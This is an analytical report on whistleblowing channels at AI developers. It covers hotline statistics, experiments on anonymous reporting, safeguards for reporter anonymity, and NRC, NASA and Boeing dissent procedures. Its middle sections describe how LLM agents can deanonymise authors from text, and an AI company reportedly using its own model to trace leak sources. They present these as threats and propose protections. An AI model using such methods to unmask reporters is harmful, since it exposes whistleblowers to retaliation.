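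Two-way messaging with anonymous reporters works only if they log in again, and most don't. At the typical organisation, reporters returned at least once in 31 per cent of anonymous cases, up from 26 per cent in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36 per cent. Some had no need to return because their first message contained everything. But a company that plans to ask its questions later will usually get no answer. An engineer who reports a skipped test anonymously should assume that the first message may be the only one the investigator can use.

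Cameron says a fast reply brings reporters back. NAVEX could test this by comparing return rates for cases that got a reply within two days and cases that got one after two weeks. The overall return rate can't show whether speed matters, because people who care more about a case may both write better reports and check for replies more often.

Anonymity seems to delay the average case very little. NAVEX found that anonymous cases took only a few days longer to close than named ones in 2025. This is surprising, given the wait between messages, but handlers may close some anonymous cases early when the reporter doesn't reply, which would lower the average. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how long a technical case takes when the reporter stays in contact, since the continued exchange may lengthen it.

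### Which cases count as substantiated

At the typical organisation in NAVEX's data, investigators substantiated 50 per cent of named reports and 34 per cent of anonymous ones. For these rates, NAVEX counts only reports that investigators either substantiated or rejected. It excludes cases closed for insufficient information, and anonymous reports seem more likely to be closed for that reason.

In an invented example, a company receives 100 named and 100 anonymous reports, and closes 5 of the named and 30 of the anonymous ones for lack of information. At NAVEX's rates of 50 per cent for named reports and 34 per cent for anonymous ones, it substantiates about 48 of the remaining 95 named reports and 24 of the remaining 70 anonymous ones. A named report is then twice as likely as an anonymous one to be substantiated, compared with about 1.5 times as likely at NAVEX's rates alone.

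The lower rate for anonymous reports may be because the reporters saw less, accused more powerful people or didn't answer a question that would have settled the matter, so it doesn't show that they are less honest. A company that discarded anonymous reports would lose many that its investigators would have found true.

Retaliation has the lowest substantiation rate of NAVEX's 24 types, at 16 per cent. This may be because many employees mistake an ordinary bad review for punishment. Retaliation is also hard to prove, because a manager can usually offer another reason for the review, and the investigator works for the same company as the manager. We can't tell from the rate how much each explanation matters, because it measures what investigators concluded rather than what happened. Similarly, if an investigator rejects a true AI safety report because they lack the technical knowledge to assess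 it, the company will record it as unsubstantiated, just as it would a false report.

Organisations took no action in 13.7 per cent of substantiated cases in 2025, the lowest share in five years. The share was 35.9 per cent among organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees, a group that would include a small AI developer.

### Whether busy hotlines prevent lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2018) argue in *Harvard Business Review* that it is a mistake to treat a busy hotline as a bad sign, as some executives do. They describe leadership teams whose stated goal was to have no reports at all. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. NAVEX supplied the data for the 2018 version of this work.

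They measured use of the system by how many reports employees filed, how much information each report contained, and how often managers opened and reviewed the reports. The last measure matters because employees can file many reports that nobody reads.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' own summary of the earlier version, reports the size of the link. When two companies' hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of typical distance from the average, the heavier user had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. The 2020 paper also contains the finding on government fines that U4 cites.

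Companies with busy hotlines faced fewer lawsuits, and Stubben and Welch found no sign that employees at those companies complained to regulators more often. Those companies should have faced more lawsuits if the number of reports simply reflected the number of problems. The findings are therefore good evidence that a board should not take a rise in reports as proof of a rise in wrongdoing.

It is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines heavily also tended to be older and more profitable, and to give shareholders more power over management. Companies with signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less. Welch told the law firm Constantine Cannon that companies with more internal reports are "soliciting more" of them. Good management could therefore explain both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but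 it is much harder to measure whether a chief executive listens. Lawsuits could also affect reporting, since a company that expects to be sued might discourage employees from putting complaints in writing.

A stronger test would follow companies that had to improve their hotlines for a reason unrelated to how well the companies were managed, such as a new law, and compare them with similar companies that didn't have to. SB 53 is such a law, but it covers too few developers for a meaningful comparison. Stubben and Welch also found that fast-growing companies used their reporting systems less, so AI developers may differ from the companies behind the main result.

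NAVEX is less cautious about cause and effect in its marketing. *Whistleblowing & Corporate Reputation* claims that internal reporting systems can reduce negative press by up to 46 per cent and lower fines by millions of dollars.

### A test of 250 companies' hotlines

Hotline records contain only the reports that got through. Soltes contacted nearly 250 companies to find out how often reports fail to get through (*Paper Versus Practice*, 2020). His working paper *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018) describes the method most fully.

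Soltes picked 250 companies at random from 685 large and mid-sized listed American ones. He tried their phone lines and web links. Over two months, he also sent four questions, in random order, to the companies with a web form or email address. Each question described something that might be wrong and asked what to do. In one, a city council member who could influence the company's planning applications wanted to use its car park for his child's school. Another described a possible delay in processing invoices to manipulate the accounts. The others concerned a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally, and an employee who didn't drink for religious reasons and feared losing work to colleagues who drank with a client. Soltes gave the companies two weeks to reply and did not count automatic acknowledgements.

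He found at least one obstacle at 49 companies, about a fifth of the sample. He couldn't test another 19 companies, some of which put their contact details behind a staff login. Most of the obstacles were on the web, and the most common was a link to the hotline provider's general page instead of the company's own form. Some phone lines didn't work, and some emails bounced.

Two failures threatened the reporter's anonymity. At one company, the employee who answered the phone told Soltes he had the wrong number, then called him back using caller ID and offered to take his anonymous report. Another company's email address for anonymous reports accepted messages only from staff accounts.

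Most companies answered quickly when the channel worked. The first personal reply took 4.7 days on average, and companies did not reply to about 10 per cent of the 638 questions. This counts against Kohn's claim that most internal reporters never get a response, though Soltes tested large companies and measured only the first reply.

The content of the replies was less reassuring than their speed. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer to the car park question without asking for more facts, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. Two companies referred the question about invoices to human resources, although it concerned possible accounting fraud.

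Soltes also found that 13 per cent of the companies discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct. Companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do this. These companies might want names so they can investigate faster, but their employees may have the most reason to withhold them.

Soltes's test did not measure how well companies investigate reports. To reduce the legal risk of sending false allegations, he asked questions about possible misconduct and did not answer the companies' follow-up questions, so the test stopped where an investigation would begin. He cites the security company ADT, whose forensic audit manager wrote that the hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year but that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. Staff had called at least seven times over two years about what turned out to be a single theft scheme. The scheme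 cost ADT over $100,000, but a proper response to the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

Employees can try the easiest parts of this test before they need the hotline. An engineer can use a personal phone and a private network to check that the web link opens the right company's form without a work login, then call the phone line and ask whether it accepts anonymous reports. The engineer can also ask about an unrelated rule to see how long a personal reply takes and whether it makes sense. That question shouldn't mention the launch the engineer is worried about, because handlers could connect it with a later report.

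An AI developer could have an outsider submit a realistic technical question every few months and record how long the question takes to reach someone who can answer it. Soltes suggests that prosecutors run similar tests before giving a company credit for its hotline.

### Employees who stay silent

Hotline records leave out people who decide not to use the hotline. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Only half of these whistleblowers had reported internally before contacting regulators. They were less likely to do so at companies with weaker governance. Those companies were also less likely to investigate internal reports and more likely to retaliate, so employees seem to have judged the risk fairly well. The sample covers people who went on to sue for a reward,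 so the share of all whistleblowers who report internally first may be higher.

This makes a low number of retaliation complaints hard to interpret. It may mean that managers rarely retaliate, or that the people most likely to suffer retaliation never made an initial report.

Surveys can reach people whom hotline records miss, but survey evidence on AI is still limited. HRreview's *Workers 'staying silent' over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* covers research on workplaces that use AI tools, not on AI developers. The research includes a warning that employees under pressure to embrace AI may keep quiet for fear of seeming opposed to innovation, which is plausible, but the warning does not establish how common this is. The University of Manchester reports a study in which AI engineers recognised ethical risks but workplace culture kept them from acting. The researchers plan a larger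 survey to test that finding.

The most relevant survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report. As with AIWI's earlier research, employees choose whether to take part, so the results may not represent all staff. A response rate would be meaningful only if AIWI knew how many people had received an invitation.

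Like hotline operators, AIWI has to decide whether to trust people it can't identify. Survey respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for suspicious patterns in the responses. It promises to collect no metadata, yet its checks include monitoring "metadata on survey completion". AIWI presumably means that it collects nothing that identifies a person, but an engineer deciding whether to respond would want it to say so explicitly.

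## Experiments and technical tests of anonymity

Hotline records cover only the channels a company already has, so researchers can't use them to learn what the same employees would do with a different one. Experiments can get closer to an answer because researchers assign the channels at random. Technical tests can partly answer a separate question, whether a channel would keep the employees who use it anonymous.

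### Whether people report more when they can stay anonymous

In *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, Kaplan and Schultz (2007) gave 90 evening MBA students three short stories about workplace wrongdoing. The students had worked for nearly nine years on average. One group could report under their own names to management or the internal audit department. The other group could also use an anonymous hotline run by an independent company. For each story, the students rated how likely they were to use each channel, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

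The hotline drew people away from the other channels. The average rating for telling management was 5.6 without a hotline and 4.8 with one. For internal audit, the average fell from 4.8 to about 4.0, mostly because of the two stories about fraud. The hotline's average rating was 4.1.

Kaplan and Schultz's results don't support their suggestion that adding a hotline might reduce overall reporting. They based it on the fraud stories, where the students rated the hotline slightly lower than the other group rated management. But the two sets of ratings were similar in their own statistical test, and averages can't show how many people would report. If one employee would only tell a manager and another would only use a hotline, both channels get middling averages even though both people would report.

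The third story is the closest to an AI safety complaint. A support worker overhears consultants describing a new system's test results as terrible, and the lead consultant later insists that they were great. Students who had the hotline rated it at only 2.6 for this story and telling management at 5.8. The evidence was a single overheard remark, which may have discouraged them from using a formal channel. The accused was also an outsider. On a nine-point scale, the students rated the personal risk of reporting under their own name at 5.0 in this story, and at about 7.5 in the two where the accused was the employee's boss. An engineer whose team lead skipped a test is in the riskier position, because the accused is the engineer's boss.

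Kaplan and Schultz also varied the independence of the internal audit department. Some students read that it answered to the board's audit committee, employed certified auditors and paid no bonuses. Others read that it answered to the chief financial officer, had few certified staff and offered performance pay. The department's independence made no significant difference to students' willingness to use it. The analysis excluded 17 of the 90 students because they could not correctly say who supervised the department. Employees may be even less attentive to an organisation chart, so making investigators independent will probably improve investigations but not necessarily increase reporting.

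People may be less willing to report through a hotline run by an outside operator. *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards* (Kaplan, Pany and colleagues, 2009) compared a hotline with strong safeguards, including an outside operator, to a weaker one run by the company. Unexpectedly, participants were more willing to report fraud through the weaker one. A second experiment changed only who ran the hotline, and participants again preferred the internal version. In *An examination of the effect of inquiry and auditor type*, participants were also more willing to tell an internal auditor about fraud than an external one, perhaps because they expected an insider to understand the problem or act on it. *Effective Speak Up Arrangements* (Vandekerckhove, 2016) found that employing independent people to run a channel helps build trust in it. These findings are compatible if employees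 want handlers who work for the company but don't answer to the managers they might accuse.

Anonymity seems to matter most after a company has mishandled an earlier report. Kaplan, Pany and colleagues (2012), in *An examination of anonymous and non-anonymous fraud reporting channels*, told participants what had happened after an earlier employee reported under their own name. If that employee had suffered retaliation, or the wrongdoer had faced no consequences, participants were less willing to give their own names but no less willing to report anonymously. Otherwise, they were about equally willing to use either channel. A company with a good record may therefore find that few employees use its anonymous channel and conclude that it is unnecessary, even though employees may need it after the first badly handled case.

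None of these experiments varied how quickly the company replied, so they can't test the advice that a fast answer keeps reporters engaged.

### Whether investigators believe anonymous reporters

The most obviously relevant study is unusable because the journal retracted it in 2015. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members judged an allegation against executives and decided how much to spend investigating it. Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) reported that the paper suggested an anonymous whistleblower might be less effective than a known one. According to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (2015), Hunton's university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge.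 He had also produced the data for the whistleblowing study, and he gave the journal no evidence that they were valid.

In a similar case, the *Journal of Financial Crime* retracted a 2023 article on what makes people willing to report. The *Retraction notice* cites statistical errors and evidence of fabrication. A company that relies on a summary of this research should check whether the summary still includes either study.

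In the experiment in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, investigators judged simulated messages from a whistleblower. They found an anonymous whistleblower less credible than a named one when the whistleblower only sent a report, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the two sides exchanged messages. In *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, Young (2015) also concluded from an experiment about financial wrongdoing that two-way contact can narrow the gap. One of his chapters has almost the same title as the first article, so the findings may not be independent.

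The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that investigators trusted both authors equally. But the explanation is plausible, since each answer gives the investigator something to check. If it is correct, only the minority of anonymous reporters who log in again would benefit, and the rest would face whatever doubt investigators feel about a single unsigned message.

### From scenarios to conduct

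An average answer of 5 out of 7 is weak evidence of how many people would report wrongdoing. Students risk nothing by saying on a questionnaire that they would probably report it. Kaplan and Schultz acknowledged that fear and anger play a smaller part in an experiment than in a real workplace, and only 29 per cent of their participants had ever discovered wrongdoing by someone senior to them.

Comparisons between groups are more trustworthy, because both groups answered under the same artificial conditions. Even these comparisons could come out differently when a career is at stake. Fear would probably make an anonymous channel more attractive than it was in the classroom, which would fit the high share of anonymous reports that hotline companies record. The stories were about accounts, theft and a computer installation, so we can't infer from them how AI engineers weigh a small chance of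 a catastrophe.

More than a quarter of the students in Kaplan and Schultz's study were not sure whether their own employer had an anonymous channel. This finding does not rely on students imagining a situation.

### How a company could work out who wrote a report

Participants in these experiments had no reason to doubt that the hotline would keep them anonymous. Kaplan and Schultz told their participants that the operator had a strong reputation for protecting privacy. A real whistleblower can lose anonymity in at least five ways, and a hotline operator can do little about most of them.

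The best-known threat to a reporter's anonymity is metadata, such as the network address of the reporter's computer, a phone number, or an author's name stored inside an attached file. Young designed a reporting system that would use Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from, and would remove such data from attachments. In two online experiments, he found that people expected online systems to protect their anonymity significantly better than phone hotlines or open-door policies. That expectation may be correct for metadata, but not for other information that could identify a reporter.

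Access logs record who opened a file and when, so an engineer who opens the launch record on Monday and files a report on Tuesday may stand out even if the hotline has no technical flaws. The report itself can identify its author through its writing style or through facts that few people knew. An investigator can also reveal who the reporter is through the questions they ask, for instance by mentioning a remark made in a small meeting.

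Better security can make it harder for whistleblowers to stay anonymous. People who spoke to The Indian Express for *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. One of them said that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security. Tighter access makes it harder to steal a model, but it also means that fewer people could have seen any given record, so there are fewer possible sources for a report that quotes it.

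### What language models can infer from text

Identifying who wrote an anonymous text used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do it cheaply. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave an AI agent with web access a summary of what each person had revealed. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67 per cent) and misidentified 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

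In a second test, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When Lermen and colleagues set the system to be cautious enough that 99 per cent of its guesses were right, it still matched 45 per cent of the people. An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as employers and cities, matched 0.1 per cent.

Matching was easier when the pool was smaller and when the system had more information. With 90 per cent of its guesses right, the system found 55 per cent of people among 89,000 accounts and 68 per cent among 1,000. Lermen and colleagues also split the posts of Reddit users who discussed films into two sets and used the system to match them. At the same accuracy, it found 3 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

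These rates probably overstate the danger to people who try to hide. Lermen and colleagues point out that someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile may never have cared about anonymity. Their most realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews. The researchers judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, but they could not fully verify this.

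A hotline report may be only a page long, whereas the Reddit users in another of the tests had written hundreds of comments, so the report's author should be harder to identify. But a company has dozens or hundreds of candidates instead of 89,000, and may have years of their emails and chat messages to compare with the report. Lermen and colleagues did not test workplace reports, so the success rate for them is unknown. They used models such as GPT-5.2, and AI companies now have stronger ones.

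Their system also relied heavily on what people revealed about their lives and work, and writing style was only one possible clue. An engineer who has an AI tool reword a report may hide a favourite phrase but will leave in the facts that could identify them.

Matching can also identify the wrong person. At 90 per cent accuracy, one in ten of the people a company identified would not have written the report. The matching tests described here also guaranteed that the right account was in the pool, but a company's search might leave out the real author. For example, a manager who wrongly assumes that the author attended a certain meeting could search only among those who did, and suspect someone who never complained.

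### OpenAI's search for leaks

At least one AI company has reportedly used its own model to look for the sources of leaks. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarised a report in The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. According to that report, when a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and emails. The model finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. Because this method relies on access to the information, rewriting the leaked text would offer little protection.

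It is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. ITC.ua's *OpenAI запустила кастомний ChatGPT, який слідкує за листуванням працівників* found no dismissal publicly tied to it and reported that OpenAI had not explained in detail how the tool works or how widely the company uses it.

OpenAI has been more open about a different investigation. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI said its internal models had helped trace the device to him. In the Cybernews article *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, security adviser Adam Pilton said that people probably did the main work and that the company had a marketing motive to credit its AI. He also thought evidence could have come from the engineer's chatbot conversations. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the wider security programme to The Indian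 Express, saying it identifies risks and responds decisively.

OpenAI distinguishes between leaks and complaints. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that the company dismissed three safety researchers that autumn after a leak inquiry in which security officers examined their personal phones. OpenAI said afterward that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, and its full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

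None of these reports suggests that OpenAI has used its leak-tracing tool on an internal whistleblower complaint. But the tool could trace the source of a hotline message just as easily as that of a news article. OpenAI's current whistleblowing policy does not expressly ban identifying people who report concerns, so employees have to trust that nobody will use the tool this way.

### Forty people who knew

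The details in a report can narrow down who wrote it, even if the hotline hides all metadata and nobody uses AI to find the author. In the skipped-test example, 40 people know that the team skipped the biological test by the time the engineer files the report. The report describes the meeting at which the team lead decided to launch without the test, and 12 of the 40 attended that meeting. It also quotes a line from the launch log that only three of those 12 had seen.

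The company can now narrow the source of the report to three people. A random guess would be right one time in three, compared with one in 40 if the report had mentioned only the missing test. The team lead wouldn't have to guess at random, because the engineer had already asked about the test in the group chat. A manager who wants revenge might also punish the wrong person, so poor protection endangers the two colleagues who said nothing as well.

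The account of the meeting is more useful to the investigation than the quotation. The quotation reduces the group from 12 to three but adds little, because the investigator can find the same line in the log if the engineer gives only the model version and launch date. That would leave 12 candidates. The account of the meeting may show that the team lead knowingly skipped the test. Leaving it out would restore the group of 40 but could make misconduct look like a mistake.

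### Safeguards and what they cost

If a reporter hasn't made this calculation, the handlers can. One handler could keep the original report and give the investigator a version without the quotation.

| How the reporter could be found | Safeguard | Cost to the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Use a channel outside the company's network and strip identifying data from attachments | Harder to check that a file is genuine or when someone created it |
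| Access logs | Let only a named person outside the accused team search them, and record each search | Slower if someone really is stealing files |
| Knowledge of the facts | Withhold details that only a few people knew | The investigator may miss evidence of intent |
| Writing style | Paraphrase the report before passing it on | A handler without technical knowledge may distort it |
| The investigator's questions | Ask all 12 attendees the same questions | Nine more interviews than questioning the three who saw the log, and more people learn of the inquiry |

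The extra interviews may be worth the effort. In *An examination of the effect of inquiry and auditor type*, people were more willing to disclose fraud to an auditor who asked them about it. If another attendee describes the meeting when asked, the company has a second source and no longer needs to rely on the anonymous report.

Paraphrasing a report to protect the engineer who wrote it can make the complaint too vague to investigate, as when a handler changes "nobody ran the biological test" to "there are concerns about testing." The person who edits the report therefore needs some of the technical knowledge that companies usually look for only in the investigator.

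A company also needs a rule against trying to identify reporters, and the rule has to bind its most senior people. Barclays formally warned its chief executive, Jes Staley, and cut his variable pay after he tried to unmask a whistleblower. Horne cites the case in *Trying to unmask the identity* and recommends that companies write such a ban into their policies. He runs a hotline business, but the advice is sound. An AI company should go further and block its leak-tracing tools from searching for the author of a hotline report. The drawback is that it may never find out who sent a deliberately false report.

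The company could ask the reporter before passing on any detail that points to only a few people. This lets the reporter judge the risk, but many anonymous reporters never return to answer, so the company needs a default for when it gets no reply, such as passing on only what at least ten people knew. In the example, the investigator would learn about the meeting but not the quotation.

A company often doesn't need to make an exception for an urgent danger, because it can act on the fact known to the most people. For example, it can run the missing biological test without revealing that anyone complained about the meeting or had seen the log.

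## How expert panels review technical dissent

Running the missing biological test would show what the model can do, but not whether the team had good reason to launch without it. Most of the people who could judge that work with the team lead. Nuclear, space and aviation organisations have faced the same problem for much longer than AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has an especially detailed procedure for it.

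### Filing a differing professional opinion

NRC (2023) sets out its Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme in Management Directive 10.159. The agency revised the programme in March 2026, mainly to speed it up, so this section describes the 2023 version. Almost any employee or contractor can file a DPO to challenge a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. The exceptions include the commissioners and staff in certain confidential or policy-making posts. A separate procedure, non-concurrence, covers positions still in draft.

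The programme is for disagreements, while allegations of fraud or misconduct go to the agency's inspector general. A DPO panel can therefore decide whether a calculation was right without deciding whether a colleague behaved badly.

Filers normally have to discuss the problem with their managers first. They then describe the agency's position, explain why they think it is wrong, and rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. They also list the expertise a reviewer would need and can propose panel members in order of preference. They may do all this during working hours.

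The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't accept anonymous differing professional opinions (DPOs). Someone who wants confidentiality can give an unsigned DPO to a manager or the programme manager, who files it on their behalf and passes messages between them and the panel.

### From the panel to the decision

The time goals in the 2023 directive add up to 135 business days, or a little over six months.

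| Stage | Goal in business days |
|---|---|
| Programme manager screens the DPO | 10 |
| Both sides try to settle it informally | 10 |
| NRC appoints the panel | 10 |
| Panel reviews the issue and reports | 75 |
| Senior manager decides | 30 |

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a panel normally has three members, one of them from the filer's list of candidates. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from an office other than the one handling the case, and can't be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. Members should have no authority over the filer and, as far as possible, no part in forming the disputed position. They also need the relevant knowledge and enough time. They are usually NRC staff, but the panel can consult outside experts, such as those at national laboratories.

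The panel first writes a short summary of the issues and asks the filer to agree to it, which prevents the panel from answering an easier question than the one the filer asked. The panel is not supposed to consider the filer's qualifications or motives. The filer gets a copy of the panel's report.

The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. This is the programme's main weakness, because that person may have to admit that their own office was wrong. The decision-maker must at least give reasons in enough detail for an independent reader to follow.

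Employees, but not contractors, then have 15 business days to appeal. Appeals go to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The NRC aims to answer within 77 business days, and there is no further appeal.

The NRC posts closed cases on an internal website. Filers can ask for public release, with their names removed if they wish, but the decision-maker has the final say on which parts to release.

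### How long cases take

In one completed case, DPO-2008-001, an NRC employee named Architzel objected to how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling. He thought the review focused on compliance rather than on whether the plants had fixed the underlying danger. According to the NRC memo appointing the panel, he nominated one of its three members.

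According to the NRC case file, the programme manager forwarded the DPO on 16 October 2008 to the decision-maker, who appointed the panel on 4 November. The panel reported on 19 March 2009, and the decision-maker issued his decision on 27 May, about 150 business days after he received the case. Architzel appealed, and the NRC decided the appeal on 20 November, 13 months after the case reached the first decision-maker.

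Staff complained about such delays for years. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal evaluation, collected more than 400 concerns about the DPO and non-concurrence procedures. The NRC's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness but could not confirm or refute the others. Filers worried mainly about whether the procedures were effective, while the managers who decided cases worried mainly about the workload. Harrison recommended an early assessment by a small group of experts and smaller panels for simple issues, both of which the 2023 directive provides for.

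In October 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) was still urging the NRC to handle DPOs faster and to match the effort to the safety significance. The NRC did both in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the target time for handling a DPO fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Reviewers now work only on the case until they finish it, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs. A new screening tool ranks each case by safety significance, and the NRC won't repeat work on an issue it has already addressed.

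The agency says the changes won't make reviews less thorough, but it has little evidence yet. It tried the new approach on two non-concurrence cases, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Non-concurrences concern drafts and have always been quicker than DPOs. Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year at most, so it will take a while to learn whether the faster reviews are as good. The pressure for speed also came from a law and a presidential order aimed at making the NRC more efficient. That aim is closer to what the deciding managers wanted in 2018 than to what the filers wanted.

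### A panel that agreed with the criticisms but not the conclusion

In December 2016 an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. It was one of two serving a reactor, and the plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one out of action. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62. Troy Pruett, the NRC manager who oversaw the plant's inspectors, filed two DPOs arguing that the extensions departed from the agency's rules and practice.

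*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the agency, describes what followed. The panel had four members, including one of Pruett's nominees, and many of its 18 observations supported him. Under NRC guidance, staff should not even have reviewed a request for more than 14 days. Nobody at the agency had independently checked the owner's risk calculations before the first extension. The NRC had also refused a similar request from another plant, and the panel could find no difference between the two. Even so, most of the panel concluded that the agency was right to approve the extensions.

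Lochbaum blames the panel's make-up, since management chose three of its four members. That may be right, but the majority may instead have believed that staff broke several procedures and still reached a decision that was safe enough. An AI company could reduce suspicion about a panel's make-up by using a common arrangement from commercial arbitration, in which each side names one member and those two choose the chair.

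The panel reported in June 2017, months after the 62 days had run out. Its findings could improve the handling of later requests, but they came too late to affect whether the reactor kept running.

### What happened to people who filed

A fair review of the technical question does not protect the person who raised it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of NRC staff who had filed formal objections. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities. Only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The inspector general's office substantiated several of the complaints about performance reviews.

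Such percentages can be based on very few people. A later NRC study, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that fear of reprisal may keep staff from raising concerns, but did not find conclusive evidence that reprisal was widespread. The agency blacked out some survey results because so few people had filed that the figures might identify them. Lochbaum (2018) published one of the hidden pages in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The page suggests that nine DPO filers answered the 2013 survey. In 2016, every respondent reported negative consequences, but Lochbaum concedes that there may have been only one respondent.

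The surveys of all staff had far more respondents. In 2015, 68 per cent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20 per cent had heard of a colleague receiving a negative reaction within the past year. Even after decades of practice, a large minority of NRC staff did not feel safe raising concerns. An AI company that sets up a panel will probably need separate protections for the people who use it.

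### NASA's separate line of authority

NASA gives more weight to who supervises the engineers. It separates programmatic authority, which covers a project's budget and schedule, from technical authority, which covers whether the engineering is sound. When someone files a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, then take the dispute to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can take it higher, ultimately to NASA's administrator.

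When Harrison compared the NRC with other organisations, NASA also had an ombudsman and accepted anonymous dissent. But NASA assessed its procedure only through safety culture survey questions, so its example is better evidence of what a company could do than of what works. NASA's approach is still useful for an AI developer. If the head of evaluations did not report to the person responsible for launches, the engineer could report the missing test to someone with less reason to defend the launch date.

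### Boeing's reporting channels

Technical experts can't help with complaints that never reach them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened a panel to examine safety culture at the aircraft manufacturer Boeing, and the panel reported in February 2024. The panel began work before a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight that January, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*.

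The panel could not find a "consistent and clear" arrangement for reporting safety concerns at Boeing, according to AIN's *Boeing Missing Key Elements of Safety Culture* (2024). 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* adds that employees hesitated to report because they feared retaliation from managers with conflicts of interest, and that confusion about the safety programmes may also have discouraged them. FLYING's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* reports that some employees worried a report that delayed a delivery could affect their salary or furlough ranking.

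The doubters included Boeing employees who carry out some safety oversight on the FAA's behalf. They had the technical knowledge to recognise a problem and an official role in checking for it, but they worked for Boeing. Evaluation staff at an AI company are in a similar position, but they don't have a regulator's authority.

In September 2024, the FAA announced in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and was tracking the completion of each. This is progress, but someone would need to repeat the panel's interviews to learn whether Boeing's employees now trust the reporting channels.

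### Where an AI company can find experts

The quickest reviewer to bring in is a specialist from another team, who already has a company laptop, security clearance and some knowledge of the models. The NRC keeps a list of experts by subject. OpenAI's compliance staff, who already consult subject experts, could keep a similar list and check whether each person was involved in the launch before sharing the report. But a reviewer from another team may still hope for a promotion that the research director can influence.

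Debevoise also suggests consultants, who don't depend on the research director for promotion but may want another contract. A company can agree on confidentiality terms and arrange access with them before it receives any complaint, which removes most of the delay. If the company's lawyers hire the consultants, however, legal privilege may prevent the engineer from seeing their work.

AIWI's Third Opinion service lets employees put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. It helps the person making a report rather than the investigator. AIWI says the experts are "jointly selected", presumably by AIWI and the employee. The engineer could ask, for example, whether evaluators would normally rely on an older model's results after a developer had added a large amount of biology training data. If the experts say no, the engineer can report the problem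 with more confidence and explain it more precisely.

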